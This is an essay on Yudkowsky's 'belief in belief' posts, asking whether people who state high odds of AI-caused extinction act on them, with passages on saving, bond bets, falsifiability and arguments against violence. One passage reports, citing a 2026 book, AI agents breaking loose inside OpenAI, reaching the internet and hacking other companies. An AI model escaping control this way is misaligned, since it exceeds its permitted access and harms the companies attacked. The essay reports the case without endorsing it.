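# "Belief in belief" and whether people act as if AI risk is real

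## What do Yudkowsky's three posts say?

The phrase "belief in belief" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It means thinking that it is good to believe something, which a person can do without believing the thing itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was already working on the dangers of advanced AI and later became one of the best-known people warning about them, took up the phrase in *Belief in Belief*, a blog post published on 29 July 2007. He added several related ideas in *Professing and Cheering* and *Belief as Attire*, both published on 2 August. The three posts deal mostly with religion and don't mention AI, but they bear on a question that often comes up in arguments about it. If someone says that AI may well kill everyone, and then lives or works much as before, do they believe what they say?

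Here, *AI risk* means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe on a comparable scale, though people also use the phrase more broadly. A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they state for such a catastrophe. Two people who both say 10% may have different outcomes in mind (everyone dead, or humanity alive but permanently out of power) and different periods (this decade, this century), so their numbers aren't always comparable. *Timelines* are a person's estimate of how soon AI will transform the world. The *consistency test* is a comparison between what someone does and what they would do if they acted on their stated risk estimate.

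### The dragon in the garage

Yudkowsky published *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* the day before *Belief in Belief*. In the earlier post, he advises readers to ask of every belief which experiences it leads them to expect. *Anticipation* here means what a person expects to see, hear or otherwise experience, whether or not they put it into words. *Belief in Belief* describes someone this advice would not help.

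The example comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of his book *The Demon-Haunted World*, he imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor looks in and sees only a ladder, some empty paint cans and an old tricycle, so Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but Sagan says the dragon floats. An infrared sensor won't detect the flames because they give off no heat, and spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body. Sagan then asks how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all, and concludes that a claim that can't be disproved is worthless as a guide to what is true, however much it may inspire people.

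Yudkowsky changes the tests and the moral in his retelling. He points out that an invisible dragon is still testable, because it might breathe audibly, leave footprints or use up oxygen. When the visitor proposes to listen for it, the claimant quickly says that the dragon makes no sound. When the visitor proposes to measure carbon dioxide, the claimant says that the dragon doesn't breathe, and when the visitor proposes to toss a bag of flour into the air, the claimant says that flour passes straight through dragons. Yudkowsky notes that the claimant has each excuse ready before anyone has run a test. To know in advance how the tests will come out, the claimant must have, somewhere in their mind, an accurate model of a garage with no dragon in it. As one reader commented under *Belief in Belief*, somebody who really expected a dragon would welcome the carbon dioxide proposal, since the meter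 might show that the dragon is there.

Another reader doubted the inference, suggesting that anyone who has sat through late-night student arguments can give answers like the claimant's without having such a model. The objection has some force, since a reflex excuse may show only that the speaker hates to lose an argument. But if someone gives a series of excuses, each fitted to the proposed test, and then walks into the garage without looking up, that is much better evidence of what they expect to find there.

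Yudkowsky thinks that asking whether the claimant believes in the dragon assumes too simple a picture of the mind. Someone can write "The sky is green!" next to a picture of a blue sky, even though the two contradict each other. In the same way, the claimant can hold the sentence "There is a dragon in my garage" in mind while expecting to find only the usual clutter there.

To explain what keeps the sentence there, Yudkowsky cites Dennett, who observed that when something is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. A child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus may still feel that children are supposed to believe in him, and try to deny the doubts. Dennett set out the idea in *Breaking the Spell* (2006), where he wrote of people who think belief in God is "something to be strongly encouraged and fostered wherever possible".

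People who feel that way need not claim to believe. Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Belief in Belief*, tested for the attitude among 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries, including Czechia, Japan and Sweden. They measured it indirectly, using people's tendency to judge a side effect as more intentional when it is bad. Participants read a story in which a decision had the side effect of creating either more atheists or more believers, and said whether that effect was intentional. Their answers suggested a preference for belief over atheism, even among participants who were atheists themselves. This is decent evidence that people can value a belief they lack. But unlike the dragon-claimant, who insists that the dragon exists, these atheists say openly that they don't believe.

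Yudkowsky finds Dennett's account too simple for that case. If believing is the virtue, merely approving of belief isn't virtuous, and people who admitted to themselves that they only approved would be admitting a failing. So hardly anyone thinks "I don't believe this, but I ought to." Instead, they believe in belief and also believe that they believe.

Yudkowsky also applies the idea to expectations and motives that people never put into words. Most people open a garage door expecting no dragon, and that expectation steers what they do even though they never think the words "no dragon". Likewise, the claimant need never think "it would be good for me to believe in the dragon". It is enough to flinch from public ridicule, or from losing a flattering picture of oneself as the discoverer who saw what everyone else had missed. In this broader sense, people have *belief in belief* when they think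 it good or right to believe something, or flinch from admitting disbelief, without expecting what they would expect if it were true.

A person can also believe in the dragon and treasure that belief. Yudkowsky considers this a much milder problem, because such a person will still risk making a prediction that could be wrong, and may even stop believing in the dragon if the prediction fails.

### A cow, a quiz and a football banner

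The second post begins with someone who doesn't fit this account at all. At a panel on whether science and religion are compatible, Yudkowsky heard a pagan panelist spend about five minutes on how the Earth came to be. In her story, a giant primordial cow licked a god into existence, and the god's descendants killed a giant and made the Earth from the corpse. She plainly knew enough science to know how this sounded, and she even explained why Vikings, given the land they lived in, would have talked about a primordial abyss. But she still said she believed the story, with what looked to Yudkowsky like pride.

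Belief in belief would have made her anxious to defend the story, and she wasn't. She showed no sign of needing to reassure herself or of expecting to convince the audience.

Dennett also suggested that scholars should study much of what passes for religious belief as religious *profession*. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a class of English students who all seem to believe that an author named Wulky Wilkensen is "post-utopian" (some copies of the post have "retropositional"). An anthropologist would do better to ask why they all write this on quizzes than why they believe it. The students know when to produce the sentence even though it may mean almost nothing. *Professing* is stating a belief because a role, a group or a self-image calls for the statement. Yudkowsky adds that it usually goes beyond speech, because most people are honest enough that, having said a religious sentence aloud,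 they feel obliged to say it to themselves too.

The panelist doesn't fit here either, because someone who professes a belief to satisfy a priest, fellow believers, or their own idea of themselves as religious has to seem reasonably convinced, and she wasn't trying to. Yudkowsky concludes that she was *cheering*, or stating a belief to show support for a side without trying to persuade anyone. A "Go Blues" banner at a football game doesn't have to be convincing either. On this reading, the absurdity of the cow was part of the display, and a more plausible story would have spoiled it.

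This is one anecdote, and Yudkowsky doesn't report asking her what she meant. She may have been telling a myth whose literal truth didn't matter to her, as religious people sometimes do. Even if she doesn't belong in the category, other people do, since people shout things at football games that they wouldn't bet on.

### Beliefs as clothing

*Belief as Attire* takes its comparison of beliefs to clothes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, Hanson notes that clothes keep people warm and dry and also show others who the wearer is. The milder the climate, the more people choose clothes for what they show. Beliefs guide action, but other people also see them and react to them, so they can signal loyalty, education or independence of mind. Hanson expects the practical function to dominate where a mistake does the believer serious harm and few others are watching, as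 in engineering. He expects the social function to dominate on large elections, or abstract questions of philosophy, religion and science, where a mistake does the believer little harm and others care a good deal what one thinks. For most people, the question of whether AI will end civilisation surely belongs in the second group, both for those who dismiss the danger and for those who warn of it.

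Yudkowsky uses the clothing metaphor differently from Hanson. Hanson worries that people find it hard to say one thing and believe another, so a belief adopted for social reasons tends to become what the person really thinks. In Yudkowsky's scheme, there may be no real belief behind the stated one. He calls a belief *proper* if it controls what a person anticipates, even if it is false or irrational. A parent who truly expects prayer to cure a sick baby has a proper belief. Belief in belief, professing and cheering are improper, and arguably "not belief at all". To these he adds *belief as attire*, a stated belief that signals belonging to a group.

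His example is how Americans talk about the September 11 hijackers. He writes that the hijackers undoubtedly saw themselves as heroes, but nobody sensible would say so in an Alabama bar, because it sounds like something the enemy would say. Calling the attack cowardly sounds like something an American would say. Some readers answered that the attack was literally cowardly, since the victims could not fight back. They have a point, but it only slightly weakens his idea, because people can also use a true statement to show which side they are on.

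The post's most useful suggestion is that people can speak passionately for a belief out of loyalty to a group, without expecting the belief to be true. Yudkowsky thinks that people who no longer expect their religion to be true may work hard at feeling fervent, but that the strain shows. Belonging to a group moves people so deeply that they will die for it, and they voice the group's beliefs with the same passion. Yudkowsky says he is no expert on this and is giving an impression. If he is right, neither passion nor sacrifice proves that people expect what they say to be true.

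In the comments under *Belief as Attire*, Hanson proposed that anyone who feels proud that a belief ties them to a group should hold that belief less confidently. Yudkowsky preferred that they re-examine their reasons. Hanson replied that doing so is often neither easy nor reliable. Another reader applied the idea to Yudkowsky's own circle, citing the things people say "as Singularitarians", members of a movement that expects smarter-than-human AI to remake the world. The same reader granted that it isn't always easy for an outsider to tell whether someone has thought a view through or adopted it as part of belonging to the group.

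A table makes the differences between the forms easier to see, though Yudkowsky never presents them side by side and one person can fit several rows.

| Form | What the speaker anticipates | What the statement is for | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper belief | The world as the statement describes it | Saying what to expect | The speaker risks predictions, and a failed one comes as a surprise |
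| Belief in belief | The world as if the statement were false | Holding on to a belief the speaker thinks right, or dodging a painful admission | The excuse comes before the test |
| Professing | Often nothing in particular | Meeting the demands of a role, group or self-image | The statement comes on cue, and little follows from it |
| Cheering | The world as if the statement were false | Showing support for a side | The speaker makes no effort to persuade |
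| Belief as attire | Nothing that hangs on the statement | Showing membership | The speaker shuns anything that sounds like the other side, accurate or not |

### From expecting to acting

Every row of that table concerns what the speaker expects to happen, whereas the puzzle about AI concerns what the speaker does. It is easy to move from one to the other without noticing, as a commenter on *Belief in Belief* did. The commenter had met someone who predicted, from the Book of Revelation, that World War 3 would start by the next October. The commenter was sure that this person was making no preparations and would not be at all surprised by a peaceful October. Only the lack of surprise is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky uses.

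In a 2007 interview with *Science & Spirit*, reposted on a blog as *Quote of the Day* (2008), Dennett himself judged belief by conduct. He said that many people who profess belief in God do not act as believers would, because they ask for God's help but risk nothing on getting it. He contrasted them with Christian Scientists who choose divine intervention over medicine, and with people who give away all they own because they expect the Apocalypse. He also noted that believers in belief can adopt the doctrine that it is wrong to count on God for any particular effect, after which they and believers in God behave almost alike.

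Dennett's contrast works because he can assume what people want and what they can do about it. Sick people want to recover, and they can pray or see a doctor. The dragon example requires even fewer assumptions, since a person who opens the garage door expecting a dragon can be surprised whatever they want. Goals and options are less clear with AI risk. Suppose that a researcher and a bus driver both sincerely put p(doom) at 20%. The researcher thinks that changing jobs would lower it to 19.9%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save eight million lives in expectation, a very strong reason to change jobs for anyone who cares about strangers and can afford the move. The driver sees no way to change the figure, so turning up for work on Monday doesn't show whether the driver's 20% was sincere. The driver might still want to spend the coming years differently, but that depends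 on what the driver cares about, and some people already like how they live. Habit can also keep people from acting on their beliefs. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a man who learns that a bridge on his way to work is closed and drives towards it anyway the next day. A consistency test therefore needs an account of what the person wants and what they think they can do about the risk, and Yudkowsky's three posts provide neither.

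## What does a mismatch between words and conduct show?

Someone who applies the consistency test reasons roughly like this. A person says there is a certain chance that AI will kill everyone, and they want themselves and others to stay alive. If the chance were as high as they say, they could do something that would serve those wants better than what they are doing now. They would do it if they meant the number, and since they haven't, they don't mean it.

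When several premises about a person together imply some conduct and the conduct is missing, at least one premise is false, but not necessarily the one about what they believe. The person may want something else, see no way to help, or fail to act on a belief, like a man who knows a bridge is closed but drives towards it anyway.

Critics can misjudge whether people act on their stated probability of disaster if they misread which outcomes it covers. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI share human aims, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives "maybe 20%" for a disaster within a year, but that figure covers enslavement and collateral damage from wars or bioweapons as well as death. A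 critic who reads Shlegeris's figure as a 20% chance of extinction will look for the wrong conduct. For example, storing food makes sense for someone who fears a war, but not for someone who fears extinction.

### The bombing objection

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, as Brian Phillips recounts in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many readers doubted that these people believed this. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), some thought they couldn't possibly believe it, because anyone who really did would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter".

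Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), argues against this version of the test's assumption that bombing a datacentre would help. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips and hire the researchers. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. A superintelligent AI (one far beyond human ability) could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban works only if it holds everywhere, and no lone attacker can bring that about. Yudkowsky gives the example of parents who believe their child has terminal cancer. However sure they are, they have no reason to start killing puppies, because that wouldn't cure the cancer.

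Someone who accepts this is in the same position as the bus driver, who sees no way to change p(doom) however high it is. But someone who cared only about the death toll might still be tempted by violence, because even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a great deal, and Yudkowsky grants that closing 5% of AI research would buy slightly more time. He answers that violence also loses the public and the politicians whom a ban would need. Readers argued over this under the post. One cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of laboratory experiments, in which reading about nonviolent protest made people friendlier to the cause and reading about violent protest had no clear effect. Another replied that such experiments miss the power of intimidation, and that few academics would want to publish the opposite result. Whoever is right, a person under suspicion passes the consistency test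 if they think violence would fail.

Most people also think murder is wrong. When someone asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, Yudkowsky said he had not claimed this and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. People who think violence is both wrong and useless have no reason to use it at any p(doom), so their restraint is no evidence about what they believe. Yudkowsky does support some use of force. He publicly argues for an international treaty against building more capable AI, with airstrikes on rogue datacentres as a last resort. He compares this with the years after 1945, when people who feared nuclear war worked for controls on nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their fear.

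At least one person may have accepted the critics' premise. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by a reader of Yudkowsky's post, the accused wrote that he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". Even such an attack would be uncertain evidence of what the attacker expected, since people also take terrible risks out of loyalty to a group.

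### Lending to a world that may end

Saving money is a fairer test because it is legal, ordinary and easy to quantify. The Irish Times had raised the subject by September 2026 in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), whose full headline includes a question about paying into a pension.

Suppose someone lends 100 dollars for a year at an interest rate *r*, after inflation. With probability *p* everyone is dead by the end of the year and the loan is worthless. Otherwise the lender gets back 100 × (1 + *r*). The lender breaks even on average when (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1, which gives *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

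Most people state their risk over a period longer than a year, so it must first be converted to a yearly figure. A 20% risk over ten years means an 80% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of surviving any one year is the tenth root of 0.8, or about 0.978, so the yearly risk is about 2.2%. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Stated risk of extinction | Yearly risk | Break-even real interest rate |
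|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 20% over ten years | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% over four years | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 20% over one year | 20% | 25% |
| 90% over ten years | 21% | 26% |

Someone who expects shares to return 5% a year after inflation can still have good reason to buy them if they think there is a 20% chance of human extinction within ten years. If they think the chance is 90%, buying looks like a mistake. Ordinary saving is therefore strong evidence that a person doesn't believe a 90% estimate, but very weak evidence that they don't believe a 20% one. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have applied similar reasoning to market interest rates.

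The calculation leaves out other reasons to save. People keep some savings in case they lose their job next spring, and many pay into a pension because their employer arranged it. The break-even rate also depends on how long the money is invested. Suppose the whole danger falls within the next ten years, and a young worker is saving for a retirement thirty years off. If the worker survives, the money has another twenty safe years to grow, so the break-even rate falls to about 0.7% a year for a 20% risk and about 8% for a 90% risk. Saving by a young person who puts the risk at 90% is still odd, but less absurd than it looks with a break-even rate of 26%.

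How much a critic should conclude from seeing someone save depends on how often sincere believers save compared with people who only profess the belief. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of those who sincerely put the risk at 20% over ten years keep saving, and that 95% of those who merely profess that estimate do. If a critic starts with even odds and sees one of these people saving, the probability that the person is merely professing rises only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. For the 90% estimate, suppose that only 20% of sincere holders keep saving, while the figure for those who merely profess it is still 95%. The probability then rises from 50% to about 83%.

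With the first set of figures, seeing someone stop saving is more informative. Only 5% of those who merely profess the 20% estimate stop, against 20% of sincere holders, so the critic should be 80% confident that the person means it. Weak signs such as a pension, a mortgage and a long training course add up to a strong case only if they are independent, and they rarely are. A person who likes a steady life, or thinks the future will probably go well, will show all of them.

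### Believing without taking it in

Even if the critic is right about a person's goals and options, the person may fail to act on a belief because they are weak-willed. A smoker can fully expect to get cancer, want to stop, and still light another cigarette. People don't usually conclude from this that smokers secretly think cigarettes are safe.

Desrtopa suggests another possibility in *Belief in Belief vs Internalization* (2010), a LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky, who founded the forum. In the story, a neighbour says he has an invisible dragon in his garage and, unlike Sagan's claimant, welcomes tests. The dragon leaves footprints in flour, and it snatches the neighbourhood's dogs and mangles them in plain sight. When asked to show the dragon, the neighbour crosses the street and opens the garage door, and the dragon eats him.

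His belief was proper in Yudkowsky's sense, because it governed what he expected to see. But he had not *internalised* it, meaning that it didn't shape his behaviour as such a belief should. Desrtopa's everyday example is a person who thinks that feeding starving children is the best use of spare money, but buys a shirt in a sale. Desrtopa says the shopper never thinks of the children, so this isn't weakness of will. If that's right, a reminder at the till should affect this shopper, whereas a weak-willed one already has the children in mind and buys the shirt anyway.

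This explanation seems to me to fit a lot of conduct around AI risk, though Desrtopa's post isn't about AI.

In the comments, one reader went through their main beliefs, found that they acted on all of them, and grew suspicious ("What a coincidence, every single one?"). They then remembered a remark by someone who treated the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, as a retirement plan. Other readers discussed how someone would act on such a belief, and suggested cancelling a pension.

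Another commenter repeated a story preachers tell about the tightrope walker Blondin, who asked a crowd at Niagara Falls whether they believed he could carry a man across. Almost everyone shouted yes, but when he asked for a volunteer, only his manager agreed. The preachers conclude that the crowd didn't really believe. A reader objected that risking one's life takes far more confidence than saying yes. Someone who is 95% sure Blondin will make it can honestly shout yes and would still be foolish to climb on his back.

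### When inaction counts

Some philosophers explain the mismatch by distinguishing beliefs that guide action wherever they are relevant from *symbolic* beliefs, which express loyalty or identity and have little effect on practical decisions. Neil Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, argues that inaction is poor evidence for this second kind, because people often fail to act on ordinary, sincere beliefs when they don't know how to. Many people who accept evolution have learned little more than the sentence that all life shares an ancestor, which they took from people they trust and which connects with little else they think. Even some who were taught about evolution in college reason in ways that contradict it. Levy says he finds it hard to know exactly how to act on his own belief that all people are equal.

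Levy also thinks many people don't believe what they report. In one study, he and his colleagues asked people about an invented conspiracy in which the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 participants who endorsed it, 68% also said man-made global warming is a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who rejected it. Some of the 104 were presumably joking or clicking at random, and any poll about AI and extinction will include people like them.

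In some cases, Levy does treat inaction as a sign of disbelief. Millions of Americans told pollsters that they believed in "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about senior Democrats abusing children at a named pizzeria in Washington. Levy estimates that, if the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within an easy drive, thousands of them with guns. Only one armed man went to the pizzeria. Levy concludes that most of the others didn't believe the theory, and cites a study in which Lopez and Hillygus flagged 55% of those professing it as probably insincere. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy 2024) adds a group who have become so absorbed in playing at a conspiracy theory that they mistake the game for a belief. Levy looks for this group only where the belief's implications for action are plain to the person who reports it.

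AI risk is hard to judge by that standard. Someone who believed Pizzagate could go to the address in the story and, if it had been true, might have freed the children, but a person worried about AI has nowhere comparable to go to stop it. Someone who picked up a p(doom) from the news, much like the person who accepts evolution, trusts a sentence but has little idea what to do about it. A researcher who has spent ten years on the subject can't claim the same ignorance, so a mismatch between their words and conduct is better evidence, provided the critic knows which actions the researcher thinks would help.

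### Badges and half-beliefs

In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Evan Westra argues that people use two concepts of belief when they think about each other. He stays neutral on whether there are also two kinds of belief in the head. If Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, she'll look there, and if she looks elsewhere, observers conclude that they were wrong about what she thought. Westra contrasts her with George, a conspiracy theorist who told a television interviewer that Donald Trump was still running the government and the military while Joe Biden was president, but wouldn't accept that Trump was therefore to blame for events in Afghanistan. Knowing George's belief helps to predict which rallies he attends and whom he trusts, but it helps much less in predicting what he'll do when something practical depends on it. Westra expects that George's friends would accuse him of disloyalty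 if he dropped the belief, whereas nobody would call Sally disloyal for changing her mind.

When someone in a group worried about AI cuts their p(doom) from 50% to 5%, the others might ask what they learned or whose side they are on. Which question they ask would show whether the group treats the belief as a prediction or as a sign of loyalty. It wouldn't settle what any one member expects, because a person can be quite sure of a belief that also marks them as part of the group.

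For Levy, conduct is evidence of a belief that a person either has or lacks. Eric Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, treats conduct as part of the belief itself. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. Daniel tips generously and argues the point with his uncle. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tries to be respectful to a man clearing tables, he ends up condescending to him. Schwitzgebel says Daniel is in between believing in equal respect and disbelieving in it, much as someone can be brave in some ways and cowardly in others.

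Schwitzgebel's account suggests that the critic's yes-or-no question is too crude. It also counts spontaneous reactions and what people take for granted as conduct. A person who saves for retirement but lies awake after every new AI release has some of the reactions that go with a high p(doom). Tone is weaker evidence, because people who discuss a danger at work every day, as surgeons do, tend to stop sounding alarmed. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger announces the possible end of humanity like "a fun little factoid" and that Shlegeris buries it in dry qualifiers, yet still takes both men to be sincere.

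### The garage that cannot be opened yet

Yudkowsky's own test, of what people expect to see, would avoid these problems with goals and options if someone could run it, but nobody can yet check whether a forecast catastrophe will happen. A commenter on a LessWrong rerun of *Belief in Belief* illustrated the difficulty with a man who insists that a dragon will appear in his garage at some unknown time. When a sceptic asks what he expects to happen beforehand, so that they can check, he replies that he doesn't know enough about dragons to be more specific. He also argues that the stakes are huge, even if the probability is low. The comment doesn't mention AI, but this argument closely resembles a common one about AI risk.

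Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a similar charge openly in 2024, without using Yudkowsky's terms. He was replying to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Barnett understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while his own figure was below 20%. He complained that they rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, which made their view look unfalsifiable. He argued that a model good enough to justify such confidence should also yield predictions that other people could check in the meantime. Yudkowsky's reply was that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps on the way, which Barnett dismissed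 as a "cop-out".

Others defended that reply with examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but everyone knows it will win. Barnett accepted that such cases exist. But in chemistry, he said, theory and experiment give good reason to expect a mixture to settle into a particular state, and he had seen no comparable argument about AI. He thought the chess example relied on too many assumptions, including that humanity and AI would be two players in a game only one can win, and that the AI would want to win it.

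Another commenter made probably the best point on Barnett's side, which is that a correct theory of the final outcome usually predicts something that happens before it, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month, though not what colour it will be. People who forecast millions of Covid infections within five months also had a figure for the second month.

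Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who shares much of MIRI's worry, answered that if the optimists' and pessimists' theories predict the same things until it's too late, neither can be tested against the other before then. He considered this bad luck for everyone, not a reason to prefer optimism. He thought it fairer to ask whether people avoid specific predictions and bets, as fortune-tellers do. By that standard, he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

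Barnett's charge was about the theory, and he described MIRI's researchers as well-intentioned. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) renewed the charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that it offers too little evidence for its title. A person can sincerely expect a disaster without having distinctive expectations about next year. Having no test to offer is different from having an excuse ready for every test, as the person claiming to have a dragon does, though the two can look alike from outside.

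*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July 2026. Such incidents fit MIRI's view better than they fit the hope that AI systems would do as they are told. But they are not enough to show whether Barnett's 20% or MIRI's 80% is the better estimate, because someone who held either could have expected trouble of this kind.

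Estimates with dates are easier to check. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI lab at research some time in 2027, according to Wennerberg. Even years without a disaster are informative. If the danger is the same each year, someone who says 90% over ten years should see only a 32% chance of getting through the first five, while someone who says 20% should see an 89% chance. After five quiet years, the first person should be somewhat surprised, and if they aren't, they may never have expected what their estimate implied.

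Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed setting such a mark in advance. He wrote that if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. He admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely, so people could honestly disagree about whether the mark has been passed. But a person who agrees to the date now, and then explains in 2027 why a quiet 2028 won't count, is explaining away the result in advance, much as the claimant in *Belief in Belief* did when the visitor proposed the flour test.

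## Do people who warn of AI risk act on it?

The clearest use of Yudkowsky's term in this debate is in *AGI and the EMH*, an argument about government bonds. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted it in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI write. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is publicly known.) They told readers who expect AGI soon to consider betting that interest rates will rise, if that expectation is a true belief "and not merely a belief in a belief". They don't define the phrase, but they use it much as Yudkowsky does, for something people say without expecting it to happen.

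### The bond bet

The argument rests on a standard rule in economics, *r* = ρ + σ*g*, where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and *g* is the economy's growth rate. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ is how much they dislike being poor now and rich later. People who expect to die next year have no reason to save, and those who expect to be very rich by then have little reason to. Both groups would rather spend or borrow, and when fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more. Real interest rates should therefore be high if people expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich.

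Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With ordinary growth of 1.8% a year, the rule gives a real rate of 2.8%. They then add forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the chance of transformative AI at 2% a year at first, rising to 4%. They assume a 15% chance that such AI would be misaligned and humanity would die out, and that growth would otherwise be 30% a year. With these additions, the model's 30-year real rate rises to 5.9%. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Since the model's figure is too high even without AI, Chow and colleagues put more weight on the three-point rise than on the level.

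| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the model's 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecasts) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The model's interest rate depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives and very little on whether it is dangerous. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Cotra's forecasts give about a 37% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive within thirty years. If its arrival always means extinction, a lender gets paid only in that 37% of cases, which is like losing 3.3% of the loan every year. Compounding that loss with the 2.8% gives a rate of 6.3%. If its arrival is always benign, the lender gets paid but barely needs the money. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would be about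 190 times richer, and with σ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth a 190th as much to them.

So the bet tests a person's timelines far more than their p(doom). Someone sure that AI will bring utopia by 2035 has nearly as much reason to make the bet as someone sure of extinction by then, while someone who expects extinction in 2090 has very little.

The simplest way to bet on rising interest rates is to short long-term government bonds, that is, to borrow them, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. Bond prices fall when rates rise, and the paper estimates that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the value of a fund of long-dated bonds by about 60%. It reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he "is (or was)" short 30-year government bonds. He had staked some money, but the paper doesn't say how much, so it is hard to tell how much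 conviction this took.

### Why a believer might decline

Critics answered that the bet pays out too late. It wins only once other people change their minds about AI, and the winner then needs a few years when money is still useful. One critic on the same forum imagined a machine that takes a dollar now and returns a hundred the day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody should buy it the day before, or the day before that. On this view, a well-informed investor who expects the end would only spend a bit more. That wouldn't move interest rates, which depend on the savings of tens of millions of people who may never have thought about it.

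A commenter found this too clever, arguing that someone with good reasons to expect transformative AI should also expect other people to come to accept those reasons, and can help by publicizing them after placing the bet.

Chow and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They granted that the bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before markets adjust, but thought that someone would refuse it for that reason only if they expected a very sudden takeover and had a low opinion of markets. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that a takeover would be that sudden, and he objected that it is hard to collect on a bet on the end of the world, or to spend the winnings. The test therefore doesn't apply to some of the people with the highest p(doom), who expected a sudden takeover long before anyone proposed the bet.

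Borrowing avoids this difficulty because its benefit doesn't depend on markets ever recognizing the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, and can borrow 10 dollars at no interest. They expect to repay only 5 dollars on average. They should want to borrow at any interest rate up to 100%, the rate at which a lender with the same belief would break even.

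Yudkowsky has a bet on human extinction with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan gave him 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky owes 200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity is still here. Ignoring any returns on the money, Yudkowsky breaks even on average if the chance of extinction by then is 50%. The bet does commit him to a probability, but the sum is tiny. One commenter pointed out that he can't enjoy the money in the meantime, because a trustworthy debtor has to keep it available. Anyone who wanted to borrow enough for repayment to hurt would need a willing lender.

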